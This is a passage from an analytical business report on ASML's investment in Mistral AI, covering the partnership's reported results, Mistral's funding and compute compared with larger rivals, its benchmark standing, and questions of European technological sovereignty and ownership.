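These arguments support owning some shares but don't explain why ASML bought so many. At the same price, 1% of Mistral would have cost €117 million. ASML could instead have spent the €1.3 billion on development work, enough for 1,300 engineers for five years at €200,000 each per year. ASML can resell the shares, but it still paid a great deal for an advisory seat. IO+'s *Why ASML is investing $1.5B in Mistral and why it makes sense* (2025) described the investment as buying control over the AI layer that will help determine lithography's future, but the terms announced the next day gave ASML nothing close to control.

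ASML may also have wanted a financial return, or a better view of the industry that drives demand for its machines, so Jefferies was too quick to infer a geopolitical motive from the claim that ASML did not need the shares. Dassen said in October that the stake and the committee seat brought ASML closer to the AI world. Wouter Huygen, who runs the AI consultancy Rewire, told FD that the deal served two purposes, European sovereignty and influence over a strategic technology. A licence with a development contract would probably have covered most of the technical uses, so the case for the stake rests mainly on these less measurable benefits.

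### ASML's earlier purchases

ASML has often bought companies, or parts of them, to secure technology. Hutcheson lists the main deals and their prices:

| Year | Company | Technology | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Brion | computational lithography | $270 million |
| 2012 | Cymer | light sources | €1.95 billion |
| 2016 | Hermes Microvision | electron-beam inspection | 100 billion Taiwan dollars |
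| 2017 | Carl Zeiss's chip-optics business | lenses and mirrors | €1 billion for 24.9% |
| 2025 | Mistral AI | AI models | €1.3 billion for about 11% |

The Zeiss deal looks most like the Mistral one, because in both ASML took a minority stake in a company it wanted as a long-term partner. But Zeiss is the only maker of the mirrors ASML needs to build an EUV machine, while Mistral's models had several substitutes. ASML bought all of Cymer and could direct its engineers, which it cannot do at Mistral.

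Brion, a software company, is a more helpful precedent for ASML. Its methods became the basis of ASML's work on masks. Hutcheson argues that the Mistral investment continues that work, since Brion's technology now needs newer AI.

FD pointed out that Zeiss and the photonics company Smart Photonics were suppliers or potential customers when ASML invested in them, while Mistral was neither. Mistral has since started working for ASML, which narrows the difference. *ASML partners with Mistral AI* (van Gerven, 2025) treats the Smart Photonics investment as an earlier attempt to strengthen European technology. In 2023, ASML, the chipmaker NXP and the manufacturer VDL Groep helped Smart Photonics raise €100 million. That whole round was less than a tenth of ASML's investment in Mistral.

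### How investors reacted

The Bloomberg columnist Laurent (2025) wrote in *ASML-Mistral AI* that the deal had much in its favor but was somewhat outside ASML's core business. He described it as a chance to "sprinkle the pixie dust of AI" on ASML while its outlook was becoming less clear and its share price was stagnant.

ASML's shares rose around the announcement. Simply Wall St's *Why ASML (ENXTAM:ASML) Is Up 8.4% After €1.3 Billion AI Partnership* (2025) links the increase to Mistral in its headline, but does not state the period it covers. ASML was worth well over €200 billion at the time, so a rise of 8.4% added more than €16 billion to its value, over twelve times its investment in Mistral. The deal can hardly account for all of that. Fouquet told investors in October that good news about AI spending had in recent months reduced the uncertainty about ASML's sales.

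None of the eleven analysts who asked questions on the October call asked about Mistral, although Dassen had just presented the deal. They asked about orders, China, profit margins and the newest EUV machines. They probably did not expect the partnership to change ASML's profits soon, so their silence should not be read as approval.

Shareholders who preferred to receive the cash had some grounds for complaint. The sum ASML had promised Mistral equalled a quarter of the €5.1 billion it held in cash and short-term investments at the end of September 2025. It bought back only about €148 million of its own shares in the third quarter. In its results statement, ASML (2025) warned that it would not complete its buyback programme of up to €12 billion by the end of the year. It ultimately bought back €7.6 billion of shares under the programme.

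But the €1.3 billion ASML invested in Mistral would have covered less than a third of the shortfall. ASML also bought back about €1.7 billion of shares in the last three months of 2025, and in January 2026 it announced a new programme of up to €12 billion. A lack of cash clearly didn't limit its buybacks, so shareholders have more reason to ask whether the partnership is producing anything.

### What the partnership had produced by December 2026

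Neither company reported measured results at first. Fouquet did not mention Mistral in his technology update with the annual results in January 2026. In its annual report in February, ASML still described the partnership as a way to "explore" the use of AI and wrote about benefits it expected. Mistral's page about ASML, from April 2026, names the first uses but gives no figures.

The most detailed account came in June 2026, when ASML summarised a talk that Arnaud Hubaux, its head of AI programme and strategy, had given in Paris. It covers work at several stages:

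| Use | Reported result | Mistral's part |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostics | certain faults found more than 70% faster, with engineers' accuracy | pilots with Mistral |
| Mask correction | early validation of a first generative AI tool with a customer, January 2026 | joint work |
| Electron-beam inspection | more throughput at the same accuracy, no figure | joint work |
| EUV light source | more power at the wafer in early tests at a customer, no figure | not stated |
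| Component design | more than 12,000 designs explored | not stated |

The diagnostics result is the strongest because it has a number and ASML credits it to work with Mistral. But ASML does not say how many faults or machines the pilots included, or how long engineers took without the AI. "70% faster" is also ambiguous. If engineers used to need ten hours, they could now need three, or almost six if they work at 1.7 times the old speed.

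The figure also covers only the time it takes to identify a fault. Suppose engineers spend three hours finding a fault and seven repairing and testing the machine. If AI cuts the search time by 70%, the machine is down for 7.9 hours instead of ten. That reduces downtime by 21%, but an EUV scanner could process about 460 wafers in the 2.1 hours saved. ASML has not reported the effect on total downtime.

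The mask-correction result is harder to interpret. "Early validation" with one customer suggests that the tool worked on a limited set of patterns, and ASML does not say whether it beat the older AI methods. The figure of 12,000 designs measures activity rather than results, since a computer can generate any number of designs without any of them leading to a better part.

ASML's accounts don't yet show the lower development costs that Dassen hoped for, though it would be early to expect them. ASML's *Q2 2026 financial results* (2026) put research and development spending at €1.3 billion for the quarter, up from a quarterly average of just under €1.2 billion in 2025. Spending fell slightly as a share of sales, from 14.4% to about 14%, but sales growth alone can explain that. ASML might also use AI to develop more products for the same money, in which case spending would not fall.

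The published results support the modest claim that Mistral's models can help ASML's engineers with real problems, most clearly in diagnostics. ASML has not published evidence that the models make its scanners more precise or bring new products to market sooner. It has also not compared Mistral's models with a rival's on the same task, so the pilots cannot show that ASML gained more from the partnership than it would have from a licence.

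### The job cuts of January 2026

In January 2026, ASML announced plans to cut about 1,700 jobs, or 4% of its workforce, while reporting record orders. McNamee reports in *ASML notches record orders as AI boom drives sales* that most of the cuts were to fall on managers in the Netherlands and the United States, largely in the technology and IT departments. Dassen attributed the cuts to feedback that ASML's organisation was complex and that people could spend too much time coordinating, rather than to the AI partnership. Fouquet had made a similar complaint about red tape a month earlier in an interview with van Gerven (2025), *ASML CEO Fouquet*.

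At the January press conference, Fouquet said that ASML would add jobs in manufacturing and customer service that year, according to Equibles' *Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). Dassen comes closest to linking jobs to AI in his annual report message, where he wrote that ASML uses AI to become more efficient, measures efficiency as output per person, and sees the number of people it needs as a key issue. That suggests AI could affect hiring later, but he did not connect AI with the 1,700 jobs.

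## The doubt about scale: what €1.7 billion could buy

ASML's plans depend on Mistral's models staying good, and keeping them good is expensive. The best models tend to come from the companies with the most compute, meaning the chips and data centres for training and running AI. If leading models need far more compute than Mistral can afford, the September 2025 round gave the company more time but not enough money to catch up.

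Mistral's competitors have made this argument most bluntly. In June 2023, the month of Mistral's seed round, an investor in India asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, whether a small team with $10 million could build a competitive model. Altman called it "totally hopeless" to compete with OpenAI on training such models, though he added that they should try anyway. A year later Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, said in a podcast interview that some models then in training cost about $1 billion, and that he expected costs of $10 billion or even $100 billion between 2025 and 2027.

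Both men sell large models, so they have an interest in this view, but it rests on published research. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained language models of many sizes and measured each one's loss, a number for how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. When they chose the model size well for the compute available, the loss fell smoothly as compute (C) grew:

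loss ∝ C^(−0.05)

Ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 11%, since 10^(−0.05) is about 0.89. Another 11% cut takes ten times as much compute again. A company with a tenth of its rival's compute therefore has a loss only about 12% higher. But small reductions in loss have accompanied large gains in what models can do, so the company with more compute keeps an advantage as long as this relationship holds.

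Journalists have applied the argument to Mistral. In September 2026, Landauro and Howcroft's *French AI company Mistral hits $24 billion valuation in funding round* described Mistral as Europe's best chance of having a leading AI company, but "dwarfed" by Anthropic and OpenAI.

### The money on each side

A week before Mistral announced its Series C, Anthropic announced that it had raised $13 billion. OpenAI had announced a round of up to $40 billion that March. The table lists these rounds and a large share sale by each company in 2026, with Mistral's rounds converted into dollars.

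| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral | $2.0 billion (September) | $3.5 billion (September) |
| Anthropic | $13 billion (September) | about $81 billion (November) |
| OpenAI | up to $40 billion (March) | $122 billion (March) |

Anthropic raised its $81 billion through its stock-market listing, which the Associated Press described as the biggest ever. Mistral's second round was three quarters larger than its first in euros, but Anthropic went from raising six or seven times as much as Mistral to raising 23 times as much.

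Spending on compute is harder to compare, because some figures are estimates of past spending and others are plans. The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024. All the equity Mistral had raised, including the Series C, came to about €2.7 billion ($3.1 billion), less than half that amount.

The plans since then are much bigger. CNBC reported in February 2026 that OpenAI was telling investors to expect about $600 billion of compute spending by 2030. If that covers the five years from 2026, it averages $120 billion a year, and Mistral's Series D would cover about eleven days of it. Anthropic agreed in October 2025 to use up to a million of Google's AI chips. That deal was worth tens of billions of dollars and was to supply well over a gigawatt of capacity in 2026.

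### One medium-sized data centre

A gigawatt is a measure of electrical power, and the industry uses it to describe the size of data centres because power limits how many chips a site can run. It also gives a way to work out what €1.7 billion could buy. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, told analysts in August 2025 that a gigawatt of AI data centre cost $50 billion to $60 billion, including the chips. Taking the middle of that range and an exchange rate of $1.17 to the euro:

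€1.7 billion ≈ $2.0 billion

$2.0 billion ÷ $55 billion per gigawatt ≈ 0.036 gigawatts, or 36 megawatts

Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, the current type when Mistral raised the money, come in racks of 72, and each rack draws roughly 130 kilowatts. With cooling, that is about 2 kilowatts a chip, so 36 megawatts would run about 18,000 chips. Huang's range gives between about 16,500 and 20,000.

This is almost exactly the number of Nvidia chips that The Decoder reported for Mistral's planned site in Essonne. The Series C could therefore have paid for one such site and nothing else. Electricity would have added only about €25 million a year, assuming a price of €80 per megawatt-hour. Salaries would have added much more. Mistral had more than 1,000 employees in 2026, who would cost more than €200 million a year at an assumed €200,000 each. Anthropic's agreement with Google alone covered at least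 28 times the capacity of the Essonne site.

Mistral's largest model complicates the sceptics' case, though the numbers above seem to strongly support it. *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Mistral trained Large 4 on 4,000 Grace Blackwell chips over roughly two months, in its own European data centres. In the example above, each chip costs about €94,000, including its share of the building. If a chip lasts four years, two months of use cost one twenty-fourth of that, or about €3,900. For 4,000 chips, the total is about €16 million, less than 1% of the Series C.

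Mistral could easily afford the final training run of a model with a trillion parameters, but developers use most of their compute for other things. Researchers run many experiments to find out what works before committing to a long run, some long runs fail, and answering customers' questions also takes chips. Epoch AI estimated that about $5 billion of the $7 billion OpenAI spent on compute in 2024 went to research and development, mostly for experiments and other work outside the final training of released models.

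The run was also small by the standards of the leading companies. A Grace Blackwell chip can do at most about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ calculations a second at the 16-bit precision common in training, and developers often achieve around 40% of the maximum:

4,000 chips × 60 days × 86,400 seconds × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 ≈ 2 × 10²⁵ calculations

If Mistral used a lower precision, the total could be twice that. Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, is also about 2 × 10²⁵. Its estimate for Grok 4, released by Elon Musk's xAI in July 2025, is about 5 × 10²⁶, or 25 times as much. Large 4 is a far better model than GPT-4 because researchers have learned to use each calculation more effectively. But the larger companies know most of the same techniques and can apply them on more chips.

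### Mistral's reply

Mistral's answer is that it is competing for customers who want control over their AI. In its Series D announcement, *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*, the company argues that the question in the first wave of generative AI was who could build the most powerful model, and that companies and governments now ask how to use AI for critical work without giving up control of it. Mistral offers them open-weight models, the computing capacity to run them, and products built on top, and contends that no other AI company offers all three.

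Part of this is marketing, but selling to organisations does reduce what Mistral spends on running its models. A company that offers a free chatbot to hundreds of millions of people has to pay for the chips that run it. When a bank runs a Mistral model on its own servers, the bank pays for the chips. Mistral had more than 125 large corporate customers by September 2026, including Airbus, HSBC and ASML, so it can reach a decent size without data centre capacity for every user. This does little to reduce the cost of research, though.

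Smaller models are another part of the reply. Mistral Small 4, from March 2026, uses a design called a mixture of experts. It has 119 billion parameters divided among 128 "experts", sections of the model that specialise during training. For each token (a word or part of a word), it uses only four experts, or about 6 billion parameters. The number of parameters used determines most of the computation per token, so Small 4 needs roughly a ninth as much as Large 4, which uses 52 billion. Mistral says that Small 4 finishes a response in 40% less time than Small 3 or handles three times as many requests a second, depending on how it is configured.

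A customer who runs a model in-house also needs enough memory for its total number of parameters. At one byte per parameter, Small 4 takes up 119 gigabytes and fits on a single Grace Blackwell chip, which has a little under 200. Large 4 has 1.1 trillion parameters, according to the testing company Artificial Analysis, so storing them takes at least six of these chips. A small model is also cheaper to retrain on a customer's own documents, and it may be good enough for a narrow job such as sorting invoices.

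Mistral has not been content with this position, however. Its chief financial officer, Johan Bergqvist, told Landauro and Howcroft that the Series D would pay for the company's models and for "frontier research" as it tried to compete with larger rivals. The funding announcement also lists more compute for training powerful models among the round's main purposes. A few weeks later Mistral released a trillion-parameter model, which suggests that size still mattered. Mistral's executives told Franzen that the model's code name, Le Chonk (internet slang for a very fat cat), was a nod to fans who had been hoping for a huge model.

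### Building with other people's money

Mistral could also borrow to get more compute than its share sales would pay for. Lenders rarely finance research, since a failed experiment leaves nothing to sell. They are more willing to finance a data centre, because they can seize its chips and it can earn rent from customers.

If lenders covered 70% of the cost of a data centre, Mistral's €1.7 billion would support a project of €5.7 billion. At Huang's price, that would buy about 120 megawatts instead of 36. But Mistral would have to repay the €4 billion with interest whether or not anyone rented the chips, and chips lose value quickly as better ones come out.

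In March 2026 Mistral borrowed $830 million for new data centres near Paris and in Sweden. That was about two fifths of the Series C in dollars, and on its own it would buy about 15 megawatts at Huang's price. The loan could have supported more if Mistral added its own money, or if it rented the buildings and spent the loan mainly on chips.

The agreement with Microsoft in July 2026 was larger. In a joint release carried by AAP, the companies described a "multibillion dollar commitment" by Microsoft to use Mistral's expanded European capacity for AI development and to deliver Microsoft's cloud services. "Multibillion" implies at least $2 billion, so Microsoft promised to spend at least as much as all eight Series C investors had put in. Microsoft made this commitment as a customer and, according to Bergqvist, did not take part in the Series D.

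A contract like this helps a young company borrow, because the lender can count on rent from one of the world's richest companies. Mistral also gains experience of running large sites and can spread fixed costs over more chips. But it can't train its own models on chips that are busy with Microsoft's work, so the size of the agreement is little guide to how much compute Mistral's researchers have. Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Bets Big on AI, Signs Multi-Billion-Dollar Pact With Mistral* (2026) notes that several large AI developers had begun to sell computing power as the best chips became scarce. That is a good business in a shortage, but Mistral could end up as a successful data centre operator with models as a sideline, which would disappoint anyone who had invested for the models.

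Mistral tried to repeat the approach with smaller customers. In early August it introduced European Compute Units, which Mistral (2026) describes as a way to combine long-term commitments from many companies to get new capacity built. No single customer then has to be as large as Microsoft. It is unclear whether enough companies will sign, because committing for years means giving up the chance to switch to cheaper chips later.

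Mistral's two acquisitions in the first half of 2026 fit the same strategy. In February it bought Koyeb, a Paris start-up whose software runs customers' applications in the cloud, and in May it bought the Austrian simulation start-up Emmi AI. Koyeb makes Mistral's data-centre capacity easier to sell and Emmi AI makes its models more useful to manufacturers, but neither purchase brought Mistral much closer to OpenAI in scale.

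### From Large 3 to Large 4

Mistral released four notable general-purpose models in the fifteen months after the deal. Three have scores on version 5 of the Intelligence Index, which Artificial Analysis introduced in October 2026.

| Model | Released | Parameters | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large 3 | December 2025 | 675 billion (41 billion active) | none on version 5 |
| Small 4 | March 2026 | 119 billion (6 billion active) | 4 |
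| Medium 3.5 | April 2026 | 128 billion | 5 |
| Large 4 | October 2026 | about 1 trillion (52 billion active) | 26 |

The index runs from 0 to 100 and combines nine tests. Artificial Analysis (2026) weights knowledge work, coding, science and general ability equally, and bases 60% of the index on private questions or answers so that developers cannot easily train their models on them. The tests are hard. In one, the model has to change real software well enough for the project's maintainer to accept the result. A score of 5 means that Medium 3.5 fails at nearly all of the demanding work, though it may still be useful for summarising a contract.

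Large 3 came out too early for these tests. Artificial Analysis' *Análise de inteligência, desempenho e preço do Mistral Large 3* rates it below average in intelligence but reasonably priced compared with other open-weight models of similar size that do not reason step by step.

Large 4 was therefore a big improvement. Mistral opened it to developers on 6 October 2026. *Europe's Mistral launches Large 4 to challenge China's lead* (Stanciuc, 2026) presented the launch as an attempt to catch up with Chinese open models. Mistral trained the model for three more weeks before publishing the weights on 29 October, which raised its scores in coding and cyber defence, according to *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026). The overall score rose only from 25 to 26, but the extra training made the model much more efficient. Between the preview and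 the final version, the average cost of an index task fell from $4.21 to $2.06 and the time from 25 minutes to 15, according to Artificial Analysis' *Mistral*.

### How Large 4 compares

Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, is the best open-weight model on the index, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 is the best closed one. The scores below come from Artificial Analysis' *Vergleich von Modellen mit offenen Gewichten* and, for Fable, its *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*.

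| Model | Developer | Parameters (active) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic, US | closed | 65 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot, China | 2.8 trillion (104 billion) | 46 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek, China | 552 billion (16 billion) | 33 |
| GLM-5.3 | Z AI, China | 753 billion (40 billion) | 32 |
| Inkling 2 Small | Thinking Machines, US | 594 billion (17 billion) | 31 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | Xiaomi, China | 1 trillion (42 billion) | 30 |
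| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral, France | 1.1 trillion (52 billion) | 26 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | Alibaba, China | 27 billion | 20 |
| Beam 1.0 | Reflection, US | 501 billion (23 billion) | 18 |

Large 4 is 39 points behind the best closed model and 20 behind the best Chinese one. Claude Haiku 5.5, the smallest of Anthropic's current models, also beats it with 36. The ASML round has not put Mistral level with the leading American companies. Mistral does rank ahead of some American open-weight developers, including Reflection, and it has no European rival in this table.

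Money and size do not explain the order of the rest of the table, which also weakens the sceptics' case. DeepSeek's model has half as many parameters as Large 4 and less than a third as many active ones, yet scores seven points more. Xiaomi's is about the same size and scores four points more. When Moonshot released Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* argued that Moonshot was going "toe to toe" with Anthropic and OpenAI with far fewer resources. At the time, K3 ranked third on an earlier version of the index.

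Moonshot's example suggests that Mistral could have done better with limited means, but it also shows how hard it is to stay close to the best closed models. In late October, Artificial Analysis found that the best open-weight model was 3 points behind the best closed one on the previous version of the index and 12 behind on version 5. That gap widened because the new version used harder tests, which separate models that had looked similar. But when Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November, the gap grew to 19 points, with only minor revisions to version 5.

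Mistral describes Large 4 as the leading open-weight model in coding and defensive security, but the coding claim does not hold up well on the independent tests. Raschka (2026), in *AA Intelligence Index*, breaks the model's score of 26 down by category: 40.6 for knowledge work, 31.7 for general ability, 18.9 for coding and 13.0 for science.

In Raschka's coding figure, FrontierCode, the test about maintainers, counts for 60% and Terminal-Bench, in which a model works through a computer's command line, counts for 40%. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 67% on Terminal-Bench, which alone gives it 26.8 points, well above Large 4's coding total. That comparison may be a little unfair, because Moonshot had not yet published Kimi's weights when Mistral made its claim. But DeepSeek's were already out. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 28% on FrontierCode, worth 16.8 points, so it needed only a little over 5% on Terminal-Bench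 to match Large 4. Mistral may well lead on the different benchmarks it chose.

The index has gaps that matter for Mistral. It is mostly in English, while Mistral trained Large 4 in more than 160 languages, including every official language of the European Union. It also has no separate category for defensive security. Raschka warns that the index does not fully test multilingual ability or work with images. Large 4 could be a better choice for a French ministry or a Polish insurer than its rank suggests, though they would need to test it to find out.

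### Is Mistral at least cheaper?

If Mistral's models are weaker than the leaders but much cheaper, many businesses will still want them. Large 4 costs $0.70 per million input tokens and $2.10 per million output tokens, according to Mistral. Anthropic charges $8 and $40 for Fable 5.2. An average index task costs $26.54 with Fable and $2.06 with Large 4, about a thirteenth as much.

But Fable is an extreme case. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 55 in October, more than twice Large 4's score, and cost less per task, at $1.27. Price per token is misleading here because models differ in how many tokens they use to finish a job, and Large 4 evidently needs a lot of its cheap tokens.

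Mistral's small models are cheap. Small 4 costs four cents a task and takes under two minutes. But Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B, with less than a quarter as many total parameters, scores 20 to Small 4's 4. Qwen needs more computation per token because it uses all 27 billion of its parameters, but it takes up little memory and a customer can run it on a single chip. Small, adaptable models are good enough for many companies, but in late 2026 that favoured Alibaba at least as much as Mistral.

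Control and service are therefore Mistral's strongest answer to the doubt about scale. A customer can also run Qwen privately, but probably without the kind of help from the developer's engineers that ASML wanted.

### What the Series C can have paid for

Nobody outside Mistral can trace exactly how it spent ASML's money, but the dates show that some of what Mistral did after September 2025 can't be credited to that money.

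The round can have paid for at most the last part of the work on Large 3. Mistral released the model on 2 December 2025, less than three months after the round was announced, so it must have done most of the research before the announcement. However, Mistral may have been willing to spend its older funds faster because it knew the new money was coming.

The purchases of Koyeb and Emmi AI and the development of Medium 3.5 are better candidates for what the €1.7 billion funded. All three took place between the Series C and the Series D, when the Series C was by far Mistral's largest source of equity. Customer revenue would have covered part of the cost, and Mistral may have paid for the two start-ups partly in its own shares.

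The data centres near Paris and in Sweden also depended on borrowed money, and the expansion that followed relied on Microsoft's promise to rent capacity. The Series C probably helped indirectly, because banks are more willing to lend to a company with a large cushion of cash from shareholders, who lose their money before lenders do. The $830 million loan came six months after ASML's investment, and Mistral probably could not have borrowed as much on the roughly €1 billion of equity it had raised before.

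The Series C, revenue and perhaps the loan paid for nearly all of Large 4's development, even though the model came out a month after Mistral announced the Series D. The main training run took about two months and was over by 6 October, so it must have started by early August, and Mistral had done the experiments behind it by then. The Series D can have covered little more than the end of the run and the three extra weeks of training. The first model developed mainly with the €3 billion is still to come.

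## The sovereignty case: does the deal make Europe less dependent?

Mistral sells its customers control over their own AI. In September 2025, politicians and investors made a similar case for Europe, arguing that a Dutch industrial company's investment in a French AI developer would make Europeans less dependent on American developers.

### The welcome

Stéphanie Yon-Courtin, a French member of the European Parliament, called ASML's stake "a game-changer for Europe" in Reuters' *Analysis-ASML-Mistral AI deal boosts Europe tech hopes as Trump rivalry heats up* (2025). She was especially pleased that a European investor was backing a European AI company. Thomas Regnier, a European Commission spokesperson, said only that Europe needed its own digital capacities. Sten Tamkivi, a partner at the venture capital firm Plural, thought the deal showed that Europe could make better use of its "hard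 assets", presumably industrial companies like ASML.

Clara Chappaz, France's digital minister, told AFP that Europe was proving it could build "strong digital sovereignty". Parliament had voted her government out the day before. Laurent wrote that President Macron "couldn't have scripted it better" in a week like that. The Gulf Times reported that Macron had personally encouraged large French companies to work with Mistral.

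Some of the praise came from Mistral's investors. Jeannette zu Fürstenberg of General Catalyst, which bought more shares in the same round, called ASML's move an important step for Europe's AI sovereignty and a blueprint for other industrial suppliers. The analysts Reuters spoke to were more reserved. They said the practical benefits remained to be seen, and most focused on the political message.

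### An effect ASML did not seek

Before the announcement, Reuters' sources said that ASML wanted to strengthen European independence and rely less on American and Chinese models (IO+, *ASML invests $1.5 billion in European AI leader Mistral*, 2025). Fouquet denied any such aim and told the Financial Times that a gain in sovereignty was merely an "additional benefit" (van Gerven, *The Mistral deal*, 2025). Van Gerven replied that supporting Europe's autonomy is good business in the current political climate anyway.

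Even if Fouquet is entirely sincere about ASML's motives, the deal could still make Europe more independent. Mistral can use the money to train a model for a French ministry, regardless of why ASML invested.

The motive matters more for what happens later. If ASML bought the shares for business reasons, it can sell them for business reasons, and nothing the companies announced obliges it to consider Europe's interests when it does. Fouquet's later statements are consistent with a business motive. In 2026 he signed a joint article with other technology companies, published by ASML, that described them as central to "Europe's technological sovereignty". Sterling reports in *ASML CEO says EU Commission should not try to direct 'strategic projects'* that in June Fouquet welcomed most of the European Commission's proposals on the subject but objected to the Commission directing "strategic projects".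 He seems to support the goal as long as officials don't make ASML's decisions.

### What sovereignty consists of

Technological sovereignty is the ability of a state, region or organisation to use a technology without depending on a foreign supplier that could withdraw it or set its terms. Mistral's Series D announcement defines it for organisations, as control over data, models, computing power and the systems a customer deploys. A customer anywhere can be sovereign by that definition. In August 2026, Mistral announced a partnership with the Saudi company HUMAIN to support "sovereign AI" in Saudi Arabia.

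The politicians were talking about Europe, which is a larger claim. It is easier to check in parts:

| Question | What a foreign party could do |
|---|---|
| Who owns the shares? | take the profits, or sell to another foreign owner |
| Who can direct the company? | change its products or move its research abroad |
| Whose law applies? | order it to hand over data or stop serving a customer |
| Where do the data centres stand? | cut off the power or seize the equipment |
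| Who supplies the chips? | refuse to sell more, or raise the price |
| Can customers keep running the models? | switch them off |

European governments disagree about which of these matter most. France's cybersecurity agency considers who owns a cloud provider, as well as how it protects data, when awarding its SecNumCloud certificate. In May 2026, Cyrielle Chatelain, the rapporteur of the French parliamentary inquiry into digital dependence, said in a question to Cédric O that Germany would let in more providers from outside Europe. O, a former digital minister who co-founded Mistral and owns shares in it, defended the French approach in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 45* (2026).

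### Who owns Mistral

Mistral has had European and American owners from the start. The American firm Lightspeed led its seed round in 2023. An explainer reposted on steamdeveloper.pages.dev lists other investors in that round, including Bpifrance, the French billionaires Xavier Niel and Rodolphe Saadé, the Belgian holding company Sofina, and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. American firms also led or co-led the next two rounds.

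Mensch told the inquiry that Mistral would have been delighted to take European venture capital, but there was none. That is an exaggeration, given who had invested, but it's true of very large sums. O said that a good European start-up can raise €10 million to €30 million fairly easily, while only American and Middle Eastern investors can put in billions. ASML's €1.3 billion was an exception. According to TNW's *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation*, the European Commission later set up the Scaleup Europe Fund, with roughly €5 billion, so that large technology companies would not have to raise money abroad. ASML's investment equalled about a quarter of that fund.

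Foreign ownership costs Europe some of the profit. If an American venture fund makes €1 billion on its Mistral shares, its managers typically keep about a fifth, or €200 million, and the rest goes to the pension funds and other institutions whose money they invested. Mensch pointed out that some of those institutions are European, so part of the profit comes back.

ASML's investment changed the balance of ownership less than the September headlines suggested, because the new shares diluted the French founders as well as the American funds. Suppose investors from outside Europe held 30% of Mistral before the round, and count all seven of the smaller investors as foreign, although Bpifrance is not:

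30% × (10.0 ÷ 11.7) + 3.4% ≈ 29%

The foreign share hardly moves. The more useful comparison is with a round in which all €1.7 billion came from outside Europe:

30% × (10.0 ÷ 11.7) + 14.5% ≈ 40%

ASML therefore kept about 11% of Mistral in European hands that might otherwise have gone abroad. This could have practical consequences. SecNumCloud limits the combined stake of non-European shareholders in a certified provider to 39%, so on these assumed figures an all-foreign round would have put Mistral's own cloud business just over the limit. (ASML is European by its headquarters. American funds own a good part of ASML itself.)

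Foreign investors were prominent again a year later, when Samsung led the Series D. In *Mistral AI est-elle encore une entreprise française*, Boero (2026) asked whether Mistral was still a French company. The investors did not publish their individual stakes, so outsiders cannot calculate exactly how much of Mistral is owned by investors from each country. However, the new owners included the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg, the EU-backed fund co-led the round, and ASML took part again.

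### Who could sell it

Foreign shareholders don't necessarily control a company. O gave the example of Mark Zuckerberg, who owns a minority of Facebook's parent company but clearly runs it. Mistral's founders likewise say they have majority control. Chatelain objected that Zuckerberg still adapts to whoever governs in Washington. Her point works in Mistral's favour, because its founders and head office are in France, so they would have to adapt to the French government.

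Chatelain also asked Mensch whether Americans could buy Mistral tomorrow. Mensch replied that potential buyers do ask and that Mistral turns them down, a position its founders could later change.

If an American company offered €30 billion and the founders accepted, ASML could refuse to sell its own shares, but the buyer would still get nearly 90% of the company. ASML could argue against the sale on the Strategic Committee, where its role is advisory. If it has a right of first refusal, it could match the offer, but €30 billion is more than twice the cash and short-term investments it held at the end of 2025. Shareholders' agreements also often contain a drag-along clause, which forces small shareholders to sell once a large enough majority has agreed. If Mistral's has one, ASML might have to sell too.

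Together, the founders have enough control to block the offer without ASML's help. ASML's votes would matter most if the founders disagreed with one another. Its 11% stake could tip a close vote, though the founders' shares may well carry extra votes.

The French state has a much stronger power, because it can block some foreign investments or attach conditions, such as keeping research in France. Under the Monetary and Financial Code, a foreign buyer needs the economy minister's permission to take control of a French company in a sensitive field, and AI research can count as one. An investor from outside the European Economic Area also needs permission to pass 25% of the votes, or 10% if the company is listed on a stock exchange. ASML, a Dutch investor with 11% and no control, was below these thresholds.

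France used this power in 2020 to stop the American company Teledyne from buying Photonis, which makes components for military night-vision equipment. But a government can also allow a sale, and any conditions it sets are hard to enforce. General Electric promised to create 1,000 French jobs when it bought Alstom's energy business, fell far short and paid a €50 million penalty.

A buyer might also avoid screening by hiring a company's staff instead of buying the company. In 2024, Microsoft hired most of the staff of the American start-up Inflection and paid to license its models, while Inflection stayed independent. If Mistral's founders and best researchers left for California in a similar way, neither ASML's shares nor the minister's veto would do much to stop them.

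### Law, location and the American cloud

The American CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities order a provider subject to American jurisdiction to hand over data it controls, even if the servers are in Europe. In June 2025, a senior lawyer at Microsoft France told a French Senate inquiry under oath that he could not guarantee this would never happen to French data. Audrey Herblin-Stoop, Mistral's head of public affairs, told the National Assembly's inquiry that a European subsidiary is therefore not enough to make a cloud sovereign. She said that foreigners must not control the provider and that American courts must have no claim on the data at any stage.

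A customer can use a French model and still fail that test. La Clé Publique's *Mistral lève 3 milliards pour sa capacité de calcul européenne* (2026) notes that Mistral's models have long been available on Microsoft's Azure cloud. If a hospital uses them there, its data is on an American company's servers, and the CLOUD Act applies to that data much as it would with an American model. If the hospital runs the same model on its own machines, Microsoft has none of that data to hand over.

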